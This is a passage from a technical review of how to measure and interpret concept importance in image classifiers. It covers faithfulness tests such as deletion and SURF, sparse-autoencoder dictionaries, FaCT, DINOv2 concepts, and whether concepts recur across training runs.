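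The second objection is that deletion can produce unrealistic inputs or activations, so a fall in the output need not reflect the importance of what was removed. Earlier studies had found such problems with pixels. *ROAR*, as summarised in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), showed that the fall in output reflects both the importance of the deleted content and the effect of an unfamiliar image. To address this, it retrained the network on the altered images. Another study, *ROAD*, found that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), prefer deletion to insertion for pixels because deletion begins with the real image and stays closer to it.

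The second objection is convincing for pixels and early layers, but much weaker for CRAFT's deletion in the penultimate layer, where the only computation left is a weighted sum. The choice of baseline is a problem at every layer. Replacing the zero baseline with the average over espresso images would move foam from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and a deletion test cannot show which baseline is right, because running the test requires choosing one first.

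### Adding the concepts back up

The alternative is to rebuild the classifier's outputs from the explanation, which requires a rule called a surrogate. Kumar and Ahuja examine two earlier surrogates. The one in ICE rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it through the classifier's own final layer. In ConceptSHAP, the trained helper network rebuilds the activation.

Neither surrogate uses the importance scores. Replacing every score with a random number would give the same result, so these tests can't detect a profile that is too concentrated or too diffuse. Kumar and Ahuja also object that the surrogates are too complicated. In their view, a surrogate should resemble the reasoning of a person who tries to work out the prediction from the concepts and their importance. Finally, they object that both tests measure errors for a single class rather than the whole output.

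Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, simply adds up the concepts weighted by importance. For class $c$, the predicted logit is

$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, u_{c,k} + b_c$$

where $u_{c,k}$ is the coefficient of the class's $k$-th concept, $\alpha_{c,k}$ is its importance score and $b_c$ is the classifier's constant term. If the importance score is the effect on the logit per unit of the concept, this is the sum of contributions. In *FaCT*, contributions add up to the logit by design, so the explanation already contains such a rule.

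SURF compares the predicted and actual outputs for all classes in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the logits. The probability error converts both sets of logits to probabilities $p$ and $\hat{p}$ and computes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - \hat{p}_c|$$

for each image, then averages over images. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Kumar and Ahuja use both because the probability error is easier to interpret but depends mainly on the classes with high probabilities.

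Unlike deletion, SURF is sensitive to the sizes of the scores, but it works only if the scores are in the right units. The espresso's four coefficients are 4, 1, 1 and 0.25. Weighting them by the effects per unit gives the correct logit of 10, while TCAV scores of 1 give 6.25 and Sobol indices give about 2.6. The contributions have exactly the right shares but still do badly on SURF, giving 21.25, because each contribution already includes the coefficient and SURF multiplies by it again.

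A good SURF result also doesn't always show how importance is distributed across concepts. Suppose the two wheels of a bicycle are always equally visible, with coefficients of 2 each. Their total contribution is 6 whether their effects per unit are 1.5 and 1.5 or 2.5 and 0.5, so SURF can't distinguish the even profile from the concentrated one. Deleting one wheel in the penultimate layer would distinguish them, because the logit would fall by 3 in the first case and by either 5 or 1 in the second. This is a good reason to use both kinds of test, despite the problems with deletion.

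SURF works only on the final layer, and Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers for future work.

### A check with random importance scores

There is no known correct explanation to check a faithfulness measure against, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed cases in which the order of faithfulness is obvious. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. In the perfect explanation, each class has one concept, whose direction and importance come from the classifier's weights for that class. They then randomized the importance scores, and finally the directions too. A sound measure should show no error for the perfect explanation and more error at each later stage.

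The table gives the averages over ten runs. Top-1 agreement is how often the surrogate and the classifier choose the same class.

| Explanation | SURF: agreement | SURF: probability error | ICE's surrogate: probability error | ConceptSHAP's surrogate: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance | 97.5% | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance and directions | 1.3% | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

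Only SURF behaved as it should. ICE's surrogate scored the explanation as perfect even when the importance scores were random. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did worst on the perfect explanation and best on the completely random one, apparently because its trained network could learn to compensate for the random concepts. These figures are for training with cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers. With a different loss, the error of ConceptSHAP's surrogate was 0.883 in every case.

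The middle row also shows that top-1 agreement can miss large errors in the probabilities. With random importance scores, SURF's surrogate still chose the right class 97.5% of the time, even though its probabilities were almost entirely wrong. This is probably because the random scores, drawn between 0 and 1, made all the logits too small. The right class usually still had the largest logit, but by so little that the probabilities became nearly equal across the 101 classes.

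The experiment shows that SURF detects when scores have the wrong scale. It doesn't show whether SURF detects when importance moves from one concept to another within a class, because each class had only one concept, which necessarily held 100% of that class's importance. This is a serious gap for studying the distribution of importance. A more relevant check would shuffle the scores among a class's concepts while keeping their total the same.

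### Seven methods on Caltech-101

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven extraction methods on the same network, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
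| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The sparse autoencoder came closest, but its error of 0.195 means its surrogate still assigned about a fifth of the total probability to the wrong classes. It also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, InceptionV3 (0.226) and VGG11 (0.567). But on VGG11 it matched the classifier's prediction only 62% of the time, compared with 94% for ICE.

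The low errors for HU-MCD and MCD need some qualification. Their concepts are subspaces, so five concepts can contain many more than five directions. According to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja also gave each direction an importance equal to its effect on the logit per unit, as SURF requires. They kept Sobol indices for CRAFT and TCAV scores for ICE, neither of which is in logit units, so some of the gap must come from the units rather than the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja could fairly reply that people who use CRAFT see the Sobol indices and can't work out a logit from them. But it would be easy to run CRAFT's concepts with contribution-based weights, and this would show how much of the 0.878 is due to the dictionary.

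The other difficulty is that SURF compares the outputs for all classes on every image. CRAFT finds its beaver concepts in images that the network classified as beavers, in order to explain those predictions, but SURF also uses them to predict the beaver logit for a photograph of an aeroplane. With 101 classes, only one of the 101 dictionaries used for each photograph was made for images like it. Kumar and Ahuja give this as a main reason for the large errors, and note that it affects CRAFT and ICE more because they compute coefficients non-linearly. The sparse autoencoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary of 505 concepts from all classes, with five active at a time.

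This is arguably a different task from the one CRAFT was built for. An explanation of why the network classifies beaver photographs as beavers need not predict the beaver logit for a photograph of an aeroplane. However, an explanation of a single logit can't account for why the network scored that class above the others. Reporting the error for the predicted class separately from the error for the other classes would show how much each of these points matters. As it stands, the benchmark is good evidence that class dictionaries do not reproduce the classifier's full output, but weak evidence that they misdescribe their own class.

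### Faithfulness as the number of concepts grows

Using more concepts should make an explanation more complete but harder to understand. Kumar and Ahuja tested whether explanations become more complete by fitting each method on Caltech-101 with increasing numbers of concepts. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

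*FACE* reports a more encouraging pattern for its own method. On ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, its deletion and insertion scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and changed little after that. Some of this rise may come from the way the test works. If we add four unused concepts to the espresso dictionary, the logit reaches zero halfway along the deletion curve instead of at the end, and the curve's average height falls from 3.75 to 1.875. The result looks twice as good, although the explanation has not improved. The Gini index in *FACE* also rose with the number of concepts, as one would expect if many of the additional concepts had little importance. Unused concepts do not distort SURF in this way, because they add nothing to the predicted logit.

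Kumar and Ahuja suggest using the point where the error levels off to choose the number of concepts, which researchers otherwise set by habit. This would help with measuring how importance is distributed, because concepts added beyond that point may divide the importance more finely without making the explanation more faithful. A flatter profile there is probably the result of the extra concepts. If the error levelled off at three concepts for one class and at fifteen for another, with the same method and similar final errors, that would be better evidence of a real difference in the classifier than two profiles with 25 concepts each.

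## How importance is spread in trained classifiers

Comparing the points at which the error levels off would be a good way to find real differences between classes, but most published measurements are narrower. Some give the number of concepts a whole task uses, and others give the number sufficient to preserve a prediction. They also come from different networks, layers and dictionaries, so they are not directly comparable.

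### All classes together and one class alone

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. Researchers add a linear layer to turn its activations into the output a particular task requires. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 concepts on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million ImageNet images. DINOv2 describes each image by 261 activations, most of them for single patches, and the autoencoder used an average of eight concepts for each activation, so one image could contain up to about 2,000 different concepts.

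Fel and colleagues measured a concept's importance as its average contribution to the output. They did this for ImageNet classification, segmentation (labelling each part of an image) and depth estimation (judging how far away things are). Classification used the largest fraction of the concept dictionary and depth estimation the smallest.

They suggest this is because the linear classification layer has a higher rank, meaning its outputs depend on more independent directions in activation space. Each DINOv2 activation has 768 dimensions. A layer with 1,000 class outputs could use all of them, but a layer with a single depth output could use only one. The difference between the tasks may therefore come largely from their number of outputs.

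This result doesn't show how many concepts a single class uses. If each of the 1,000 classes relied on ten concepts of its own, the classes would together use 10,000 concepts, or 31% of the dictionary, even though each class's importance would be concentrated in only ten. If all the classes instead relied on the same 500 concepts in different proportions, they would together use less than 2% of the dictionary, but each class's importance could be spread across hundreds of concepts.

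Counting concepts can also exaggerate how much independent evidence there is. Fel and colleagues took the 100 most important concepts for each task and found that their directions were more similar to one another than those of randomly chosen concepts, and lay close to a subspace with relatively few dimensions. Some of these concepts may therefore be variations on the same pattern, like the ocean surfaces that ACE returned as three concepts.

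### Lemon and espresso

For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the LENS Project website shows the ten concepts with the largest average contributions to a ResNet50's logit. The concepts come from applying CRAFT to the network's last layer. Each class also has a cluster graph, in which a concept gets its own colour only if it is the most important one in at least ten images.

In the 2023 analysis by Fel, Boutin and colleagues, peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the lemon images, whereas the most important espresso concept varied from image to image. Importance across images is therefore concentrated for lemon and diffuse for espresso. The LENS Project describes one of the espresso concepts, the cup handle, as a bias.

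The contrast probably reflects something real about the classifier, because the same extraction method produced both results. But part of it may come from the photographs. Nearly every picture of a lemon shows the peel, while an espresso may be in a glass or a cup, and the classifier can rely on latte art only in the photographs that show it.

The LENS scores show a concept's share of the logit, which can't be determined from how often the concept ranks first. There does not seem to be a published summary of these shares across all 1,000 classes, although the classes would be unusually easy to compare because they share the same network, extraction method and score.

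### A network whose contributions add up

In an ordinary network, concept contributions add up to the logit only at the penultimate layer, and only if we include the constant term and the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. *FaCT* removes these restrictions by changing the network. It places a sparse autoencoder inside the classifier and passes only the reconstructed activation to the later layers, so nothing outside the dictionary can affect the prediction.

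The layers themselves are also unusual. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by weights, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. FaCT builds on B-cos networks, whose layers have no constants and compute

$$(\hat{w} \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat{w}, x)|^{B-1}$$

where $x$ is the input and $\hat{w}$ is a set of weights scaled to length one. The second factor shrinks the output when the input points in a different direction from the weights. For any particular image, this factor is just a number, so the layer acts like multiplication by a fixed matrix. A series of such layers does too. The autoencoder also has no constants, and the logit for class $c$ becomes

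$$y_c = \sum_k \sum_{\text{positions}} \tilde{W}_k(U)\, U_k$$

where $U_k$ is the coefficient of concept $k$ at one position and $\tilde{W}_k(U)$ is its effect on the logit per unit in that image. The inner sum is the concept's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit, whichever layer the concepts come from.

In one example, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of a "school bus" logit. One concept in one example can't show how the rest of the importance is distributed.

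The same logit can also be divided among late-layer concepts, such as wheels. The early and late profiles are both correct and both add up exactly to the logit, but one may be much more concentrated than the other. In the same illustration, an early-layer concept for curves supplies 2.9% of the activation of the late-layer wheel concept. If wheels supplied 30% of the logit, curves would supply roughly 1% of it through wheels. Because one large share at a late layer can become many small shares at an earlier one, a claim that a class relies on few concepts needs to specify the layer.

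Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't predict exactly how it changes when a concept is removed. Suppose $B$ is 2 and a unit gives equal weight to two concepts at right angles, each with a coefficient of 1. The output is 1.41, and each concept contributes 0.71. Removing one concept lowers the output to 0.5, a fall of 0.91, which is more than its contribution of 0.71 because the remaining input also matches the weights less well. Deletion is therefore a more informative test for FaCT than for an ordinary penultimate layer, where the result follows from algebra.

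### Concepts that contribute to every decision

FaCT ran the deletion test on 50 random ImageNet classes, with eight images per class, using dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts at several depths of a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50. Deleting concepts in order of their contributions lowered both the logit and the accuracy faster than ordering them by gradients or Sobol indices, especially at earlier layers. The comparison may be a little unfair to Sobol indices, which need many random samples. Because the dictionaries were so large, FaCT used only an eighth as many sampling designs as CRAFT, and still needed more than 32,000 runs per image.

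At an early layer, deleting only a few concepts made the accuracy collapse. The team found that these same few concepts were active in every image and contributed to every decision. They suspect that the concepts represent the average activation, so the collapse may not mean that the network's decisions depend on a handful of visual patterns. When they protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden drop disappeared, although contributions still gave the best ranking.

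If this explanation is right, the concentration comes largely from the design of the autoencoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder usually has a constant term that can hold the average activation, and an importance profile would leave that term out. FaCT has no such term, so concepts in its dictionary have to represent the average, and they receive a large share of the importance. The difference is similar to that between using a zero baseline and an average one. Someone who wants to know what distinguishes a school bus from other classes should probably report the concepts that represent the average separately.

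FaCT also plots how many concepts cover 80% of the positive contributions to a logit. At every depth tested, this number is much smaller than the number of concepts active in the image. This is direct evidence that many active concepts matter little to the predicted class, at least in this kind of network. They may still matter to other classes, because all the logits share the same dictionary. In a basketball photograph that FaCT classified as volleyball, concepts for the ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits.

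### Keeping only the top concepts

Another approach is to discard most of the concept dictionary and see whether the classifier still works. As early as 2020, *MACE* extracted concepts from a VGG network trained to recognise places and found only two or three useful ones per class after pruning. The paper suggests that the classes differed enough not to need more.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with much larger dictionaries in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*. They used CLIP, which matches images with text and can classify a photograph by finding the class name that fits it best. Their autoencoders had 49,152 concepts and worked on activations from near the end of CLIP's image network. For each class, they found the concepts that were active most often in the training images, rebuilt the activations from only the top 1, 5, 10 or 50, and used CLIP to classify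 the result.

Their own autoencoder sets the number of active concepts separately for each input, using a function called sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every concept's score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is calculated so that the remaining values sum to one. Scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.3 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so two concepts stay active. If the first score were 3.0, only that concept would stay active. On ImageNet, this autoencoder used an average of 24 concepts per input.

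The table gives the ImageNet accuracy for five designs. CLIP without an autoencoder reached 67.3%.

| Autoencoder | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 50 | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.1% | 15.8% | 22.2% | 34.9% | 63.7% |
| JumpReLU | 3.5% | 17.6% | 35.0% | 40.9% | 63.0% |
| TopK | 3.4% | 8.3% | 32.6% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| BatchTopK | 1.6% | 15.6% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| Sparsemax | 10.9% | 33.5% | 42.1% | 59.9% | 65.1% |

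With sparsemax, 50 concepts per class preserved 92% of the full dictionary's accuracy, and ten preserved 65%. One concept was rarely enough. The number of concepts needed depends heavily on the dictionary. With the same CLIP model and ten concepts, accuracy ranged from 22% to 42% across dictionaries.

The result also depends on the classes. On a collection of cat and dog breeds, the sparsemax autoencoder reached 77% with 50 concepts and 81% with all of them. On a collection of car models, it reached only 13% with 50 concepts and 27% with all of them. Recognising car models may require more concepts, but the way concepts were selected may also matter. Wang and colleagues chose the concepts that were active most often, not the most important ones, and in pictures of one car model these are likely to be wheels and windscreens, which all cars have. The autoencoders also learned from ImageNet,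 which has many dog breeds but hardly any classes for individual car models, so the dictionary probably describes dogs in finer detail.

Accuracy was sometimes higher with 50 concepts than with all of them. For photographs of textures, sparsemax scored 50% with 50 concepts and 44% with the full dictionary. Wang and colleagues think that dropping the other concepts removed noise. The selection may instead have revealed information about the correct class, because the team seems to have used the concepts of each image's true class. A photograph of a striped texture would then keep the concepts typical of stripes and lose those typical of other textures. A fairer test would choose the concepts without using the label.

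### Pasting crops together

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) tested whether a few concepts are enough by building new images from them. They worked mainly with the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 and extracted only four concepts per class.

1. Collect 500 images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not it is right.
2. Measure how much each position in the activation contributes to the class. Discard positions with a negative contribution and weight the others by its size.
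3. Run NMF on the weighted activations to find four concepts.
4. Search 11.5 million small crops of training images for the one that best matches each concept.
5. Stack the four crops into a single picture and give it to the network.

The second step changes what the dictionary contains by giving more weight to the parts of the activations that support the class before NMF begins. The method therefore treats all four concepts as relevant and has no separate importance score. CRAFT's concepts, by contrast, have to account for everything in the activations, including the grass behind a St Bernard.

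The network predicted the intended class for 996 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It already assigned many of the individual crops to that class, so Herdt and Otero Baguer repeated the test using only crops that it assigned to some other class. It still predicted the intended class for 911 of the 1,000. On a sample of 100 classes, the success rate was 86% both for a ResNet34 and for a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial images.

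For basketball, the network classified one of the four crops as a jack-o'-lantern, two as volleyballs and one as a horizontal bar when it saw them separately, but classified them together as basketball with a probability of 0.96. A numbered jersey and some feet on the floor of a sports hall were enough for a probability of 0.87. This result, from a different network and method, supports the earlier finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that jerseys matter for basketball.

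The structure of the network helps explain how it can classify the stacked picture correctly after misclassifying all four crops. A ResNet50 averages its activations over all positions before the final linear step, so the logits of the stacked picture should be close to the average of the logits of its crops. Suppose basketball has a logit of 8 in every crop, and in each crop one other class has a logit of 10. If each of those other classes has a logit of 10 in at most two crops and 2 in the rest, its average is at most 6, and the stacked picture is classified as basketball. A class can therefore come first with only moderate logits in every crop, as long as the crops don't all favour the same other class.

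Averaging also complicates a comparison with CRAFT. Herdt and Otero Baguer found that the average probability fell when they used more than six of CRAFT's concepts, and suggest that the additional concepts did not help predict the class. But adding a crop that weakly supports the class can also lower the average logit, so the fall doesn't prove that the lower-ranked concepts are irrelevant.

Some classes do not have four clearly different concepts. For Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies, the adversarially trained ResNet50 relied mostly on the dog's face, and the two explanations looked almost the same. The model gave the stacked malamute crops a higher probability for husky (0.42) than for malamute (0.26). The four malamute concepts are nearly the same concept, whereas the model seems to combine several kinds of evidence for basketball.

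When the researchers looked for concepts that separate malamutes from huskies, three of the four showed grass. They tested the effect of grass by pasting a patch of it into 128 images that the network had classified as huskies. The average probability of malamute rose from 0.080 to 0.100, whereas a black patch lowered it to 0.071. Grass therefore had a small effect, and none of the concepts in the ordinary malamute explanation would have led anyone to test it.

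### Why a sufficient set can be misleading

A set of concepts is sufficient if the classifier makes the same prediction from that set alone. A small set can be sufficient even when the classifier normally relies on many more concepts. Suppose a class has a logit of 20, made up of twenty concepts that contribute 1 each. If the next-highest logit is 4.5, any five of those concepts are enough to keep the prediction the same, even though importance is spread evenly and five concepts hold only a quarter of it. More than 15,000 different sets of five would work equally well.

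When those five concepts are removed, however, the other fifteen still supply a logit of 15, and the prediction stays the same. If a class depended on only five concepts, removing them should usually change the prediction. When a study reports both results, readers can distinguish a class with few important concepts from one with many interchangeable ones.

Both tests also change the evidence available to the classifier, so a small set of concepts can be sufficient without holding much of the importance in an ordinary image. In the stacked pictures, each concept fills a quarter of the image, so a jersey may produce a much stronger activation than it would in an ordinary photograph of a game. The CLIP test keeps the concepts at their natural strength but removes all other evidence, including evidence for rival classes, so a weak signal may be enough to determine the classification.

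The number four is also partly the researchers' choice. Herdt and Otero Baguer tried between one and ten concepts and settled on four because adding more helped little. A dictionary this small may combine patterns in one NMF concept that a larger dictionary would separate. The researchers acknowledge that a crop of a dog's head doesn't show whether the concept is the whole head or just the eyes or nose. Although their result is strong evidence that a few image regions can trigger a class, it is weak evidence about how many visual patterns the network combines to recognise a class.

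### Classifiers trained to use few concepts

Researchers can also train a classifier so that it has to rely on few concepts, but this lowers its accuracy somewhat. FaCT allows 16 to 64 active concepts per position, depending on the layer, and loses less than 3% accuracy on ImageNet compared with the same B-cos network without this limit. On a dataset of bird species, with dictionaries of at most 2,048 concepts, it loses less than 1%. The limit on active concepts applies to each position, so many more can be active across a whole image.

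Concept bottleneck models, which compute the class from named concepts alone, can limit how many concepts they use. Some set most of the weights between concepts and classes to zero, so that each class depends on only a few concepts. Others switch off most of the concepts separately for each image. The prediction for one image may then depend on five concepts while the class as a whole depends on fifty, because the active concepts differ between images.

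Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, study this second kind. Their models compute the logit for a class $c$ as

$$y_c = \sum_m z_m\, s_m\, W_{m,c}$$

where $s_m$ measures how strongly concept $m$ seems to be present, $W_{m,c}$ is its weight for the class, and $z_m$ switches the concept on or off. The switches depend on the image. Panousis and Marcos compare three ways of training them, all of which penalise the model for keeping too many concepts on. They then retrain the weights to see how well it classifies with the concepts that remain.

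Accuracy and sparsity alone can make a concept-based model look better than it is. Suppose a model has 200 concepts and activates ten for a photograph of a bird. Its sparsity, the fraction of concepts switched off, is 95%. If human annotators agree that eight of the ten are present, its precision is 80%. Another model could have the same sparsity and classify just as well with only three correct concepts, for a precision of 30%. Its explanation would be equally short but mostly wrong. The clarity measure combines sparsity, precision and classification accuracy to detect this.

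Panousis and Marcos found that high accuracy often came with lower precision, and that models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how correct their concepts were. The harm of using few concepts may therefore not show up in accuracy, because a model can stay accurate by using concepts in ways that do not match their meaning. Like the Gini index, their sparsity measure has the weakness of depending on dictionary size. Ten active concepts give a sparsity of 95% in a dictionary of 200 and 99.5% in a dictionary of 2,000.

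In a related problem called leakage, a model learns during training to use a concept's score to carry other information. The score for "red wing" may, for example, also encode beak shape or habitat if these help to identify the species. The importance profile would then show one dominant concept, even though its score combines several visual patterns. Training a classifier to use fewer named concepts makes its profile more concentrated, but the visual evidence it uses may be as diffuse as before.

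## Whether low-importance concepts are real features or artefacts

Besides the leading concepts, an importance profile usually includes many concepts with small shares, which charts often omit. Omitting them makes the explanation cleaner if they are artefacts of the method, but hides part of the evidence if the classifier relies on them. The importance score alone isn't enough to tell which is the case, because a rare but decisive pattern and a meaningless direction can both average 1.5%.

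### What the small shares add up to

Suppose that five concepts hold 14% of the importance each and twenty more hold 1.5% each. The twenty small concepts together hold 30%, more than twice as much as any leading concept. If the predicted class has a logit of 20 and the next class has a logit of 15, each small concept contributes 0.3 to the predicted class, and together they contribute 6. Removing one small concept leaves 19.7, and the prediction stays the same. Removing all twenty leaves 14, and the classifier switches to the other class.

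The switch depends on the rival's logit staying at 15. If the small concepts describe surroundings that both classes share, they may also contribute 5 to the rival's logit. Removing them would then lower it to 10, and the prediction would stay the same. Testing whether the tail matters therefore requires removing it as a group and measuring the logits of the other classes as well.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains a network's prediction of "bedroom" with a regression that predicts the network's output from the objects in the picture. The explanation has 37 objects. The bed has a weight of 4.2, which is 18% of the total absolute weight. A chart of the top 14 objects would omit 31% of the total, which is spread over 23 objects with at most about 2% each. Some of these small weights may be noise, because the regression only approximates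 the network.

### What a low score can mean

A concept may have low average importance because it is decisive in a few images and absent from the rest. If it supplies 60% of the logit in one image out of 40 and nothing in the others, its average share is 1.5%. The pile of lemons, which is the most important concept in only a few lemon images, could be an example. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that concepts with positive coefficients in few images tend to have larger coefficients in those images. Computing a concept's share only over the images where its coefficient is positive can show whether it is rare but decisive.

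Other concepts, like the grass behind a St Bernard, are present in many images but hardly used, because their effect on the logit per unit is close to zero. Random directions provide a baseline for "close to zero". The penultimate layer of a ResNet50 has 2,048 dimensions, and a random direction there typically has about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 2%, of the largest effect possible for a direction of the same length. If a concept's effect is no larger than that, the network may never have learned to use it for this class. NMF directions have no negative entries, so the random directions they are compared with should have no negative entries either, which changes the baseline.

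A concept can also score low because it shares its importance with several near-duplicates. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two concept dictionaries for CLIP. One had a single concept that responded to beer-related objects in general. The other had five similar concepts that responded to more specific features, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. If the broad concept held 7.5% of a class's importance, the five narrower ones might hold 1.5% each.

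These five concepts are not just copies of one another, since only 36% to 57% of the images that activated at least one concept in a pair activated both. Exact copies would point in the same direction, so merging them would lose nothing. Whether concepts are exact copies or only overlap, measuring their importance as a group requires deleting them together.

Some concepts score low because they are evidence against the class. In the bedroom explanation, 23 of the 37 objects have negative weights, including the coffee table (−1.5) and the sofa (−1.3), which presumably suggest a living room. These 23 objects account for 55% of the total absolute weight, but a chart that dropped negative values would show each of them as zero. Removing such a concept raises the logit, so it differs from an unused concept, whose removal barely changes the logit.

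Evidence against a class can also appear as a separate concept with an opposite direction. DINOv2's dictionary contains nearly opposite directions for white and black shirts. If one unit of "white shirt" raises a logit by 2, one unit of "black shirt" must lower it by about 2.

Some concepts encode information used for every class, such as the position of a patch in the image. A concept with the same coefficient in every image acts like the constant term, so an average baseline would reduce its share to zero. If it also raises every class's logit equally, it does not affect which class the model predicts. Comparing the concept's contributions across images and classes will show whether they are constant.

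Finally, the concept may be a by-product of the factorisation. NMF can converge to a poor local optimum, and a sparse autoencoder may use spare entries to reduce small reconstruction errors. The first test is to repeat the extraction from another random start. A by-product of one particular run should not reappear, though a concept that does not reappear may still be part of a real feature.

### Concepts that look like artefacts in DINOv2

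Fel and colleagues added an ImageNet classifier to DINOv2 and found that, for rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important concepts fired on the patches around the animal but not on the animal itself. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. A heatmap of the rabbit concept would suggest that the classifier recognises rabbits by their background.

To test whether the concept represented the background it fired on, the team covered parts of the image. The concept stopped firing when they covered the animal, whereas a concept for grass or snow would have kept firing. A background patch's activation can reflect the rest of the image because DINOv2's layers exchange information between patches.

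Fel and colleagues interpret the concept as a negation, roughly "the object exists but is not in this patch". The masking test shows that the concept depends on the animal, but not that the classifier uses it as a negation, since a general signal that an animal is somewhere in the picture might help the classifier just as much.

Three other concepts fired across the entire dataset with low coefficients, which looked suspicious. They turned out to encode whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. To find concepts of this kind, the team used entropy to measure how evenly each concept's activity was spread over DINOv2's 261 activations. Most concepts could fire almost anywhere, but some were tied to particular places. Mirroring a photograph would be a simple further test, because a concept for "left" should stay on the left while a concept for a rabbit's ear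 should move with the ear.

Hundreds of concepts fired only on the registers, four extra activations that do not correspond to any image patch. These concepts responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting style or motion blur. A heatmap cannot show where such a concept is, so a person could easily dismiss it as noise.

Importance scores therefore don't reliably separate artefacts from real features. "Elsewhere" concepts look wrong but rank near the top. The concepts that contribute to every decision in FaCT are probably by-products of its design, yet deleting them makes accuracy collapse. Removing all concepts below some importance threshold would keep those by-products and might discard a rare but genuine pattern.

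### Whether a concept comes back in another run

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training. If two runs with different seeds find the same concept, it is less likely to be an accident of one run. The same reasoning applies to concepts found in different samples of images, and the 2023 comparison of PCA, k-means and NMF measured this form of stability.

Choi and colleagues tested whether part of the disagreement between seeds comes from the way an SAE computes its coefficients. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder's single pass with a separate search for each activation $x$, which finds the best coefficients by solving

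$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x - Wa - b\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a\rVert_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the concept directions, $b$ is a constant and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large coefficients. This is called sparse coding. The penalty makes the coefficients too small, so the method recomputes the non-zero ones without it before updating the dictionary. It also penalises very similar concepts that fire together.

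The team compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, with three seeds each. They paired the concepts from different runs one to one. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity between the directions of paired concepts, and coefficient agreement is the average correlation between their coefficients. A concept's contribution depends on both its direction and its coefficients.

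ConSDL averaged 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.78 for coefficients across all four models and several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for the six SAE designs (about 0.71 and 0.57). ConSDL beat the best SAE on each measure by 1.9% and 13.3%.

Agreement can also be high for a bad reason. The table shows four versions of the method on CLIP, each with 12,288 concepts.

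| Version | Dictionary agreement | Coefficient agreement | Near-duplicate concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding alone | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 |
| With recomputed coefficients | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 |
| With both | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 |

The two versions with the highest agreement contain many near-duplicate concepts. If both runs contain many copies of an easily found concept, the copies match one another and raise the average agreement. A low-importance concept could look reproducible for this reason, so a stability figure should be reported with a count of duplicates.

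With both additions, about 9,000 of ConSDL's concepts on CLIP had a similarity above 0.7 across seeds, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. Many of the extra concepts were finer divisions of a broad concept, as in the beer example. In another case, one golden retriever concept in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, including fur, tails and puppies. Concepts with small shares of importance can therefore be subdivisions that recur in every run.

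Recurrence across runs is also informative only if the runs could have produced different concepts. The DINOv2 dictionary with the "Elsewhere" concepts came from an archetypal SAE, which requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations or of cluster centres representing them. Fel and colleagues chose this design because earlier results suggested it gives reproducible concepts.

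Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the runs in those earlier comparisons began from identical dictionaries. When they repeated the comparison on a small language model, the distance between two archetypal dictionaries was zero throughout training if both had the same start. It was still about 0.35 at the end of training if they had different random starts, compared with about 0.17 for an ordinary TopK SAE. They also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when all the activations share a large average component. The cluster centres for DINOv2 had an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, which fell to about zero when they subtracted the average activation.

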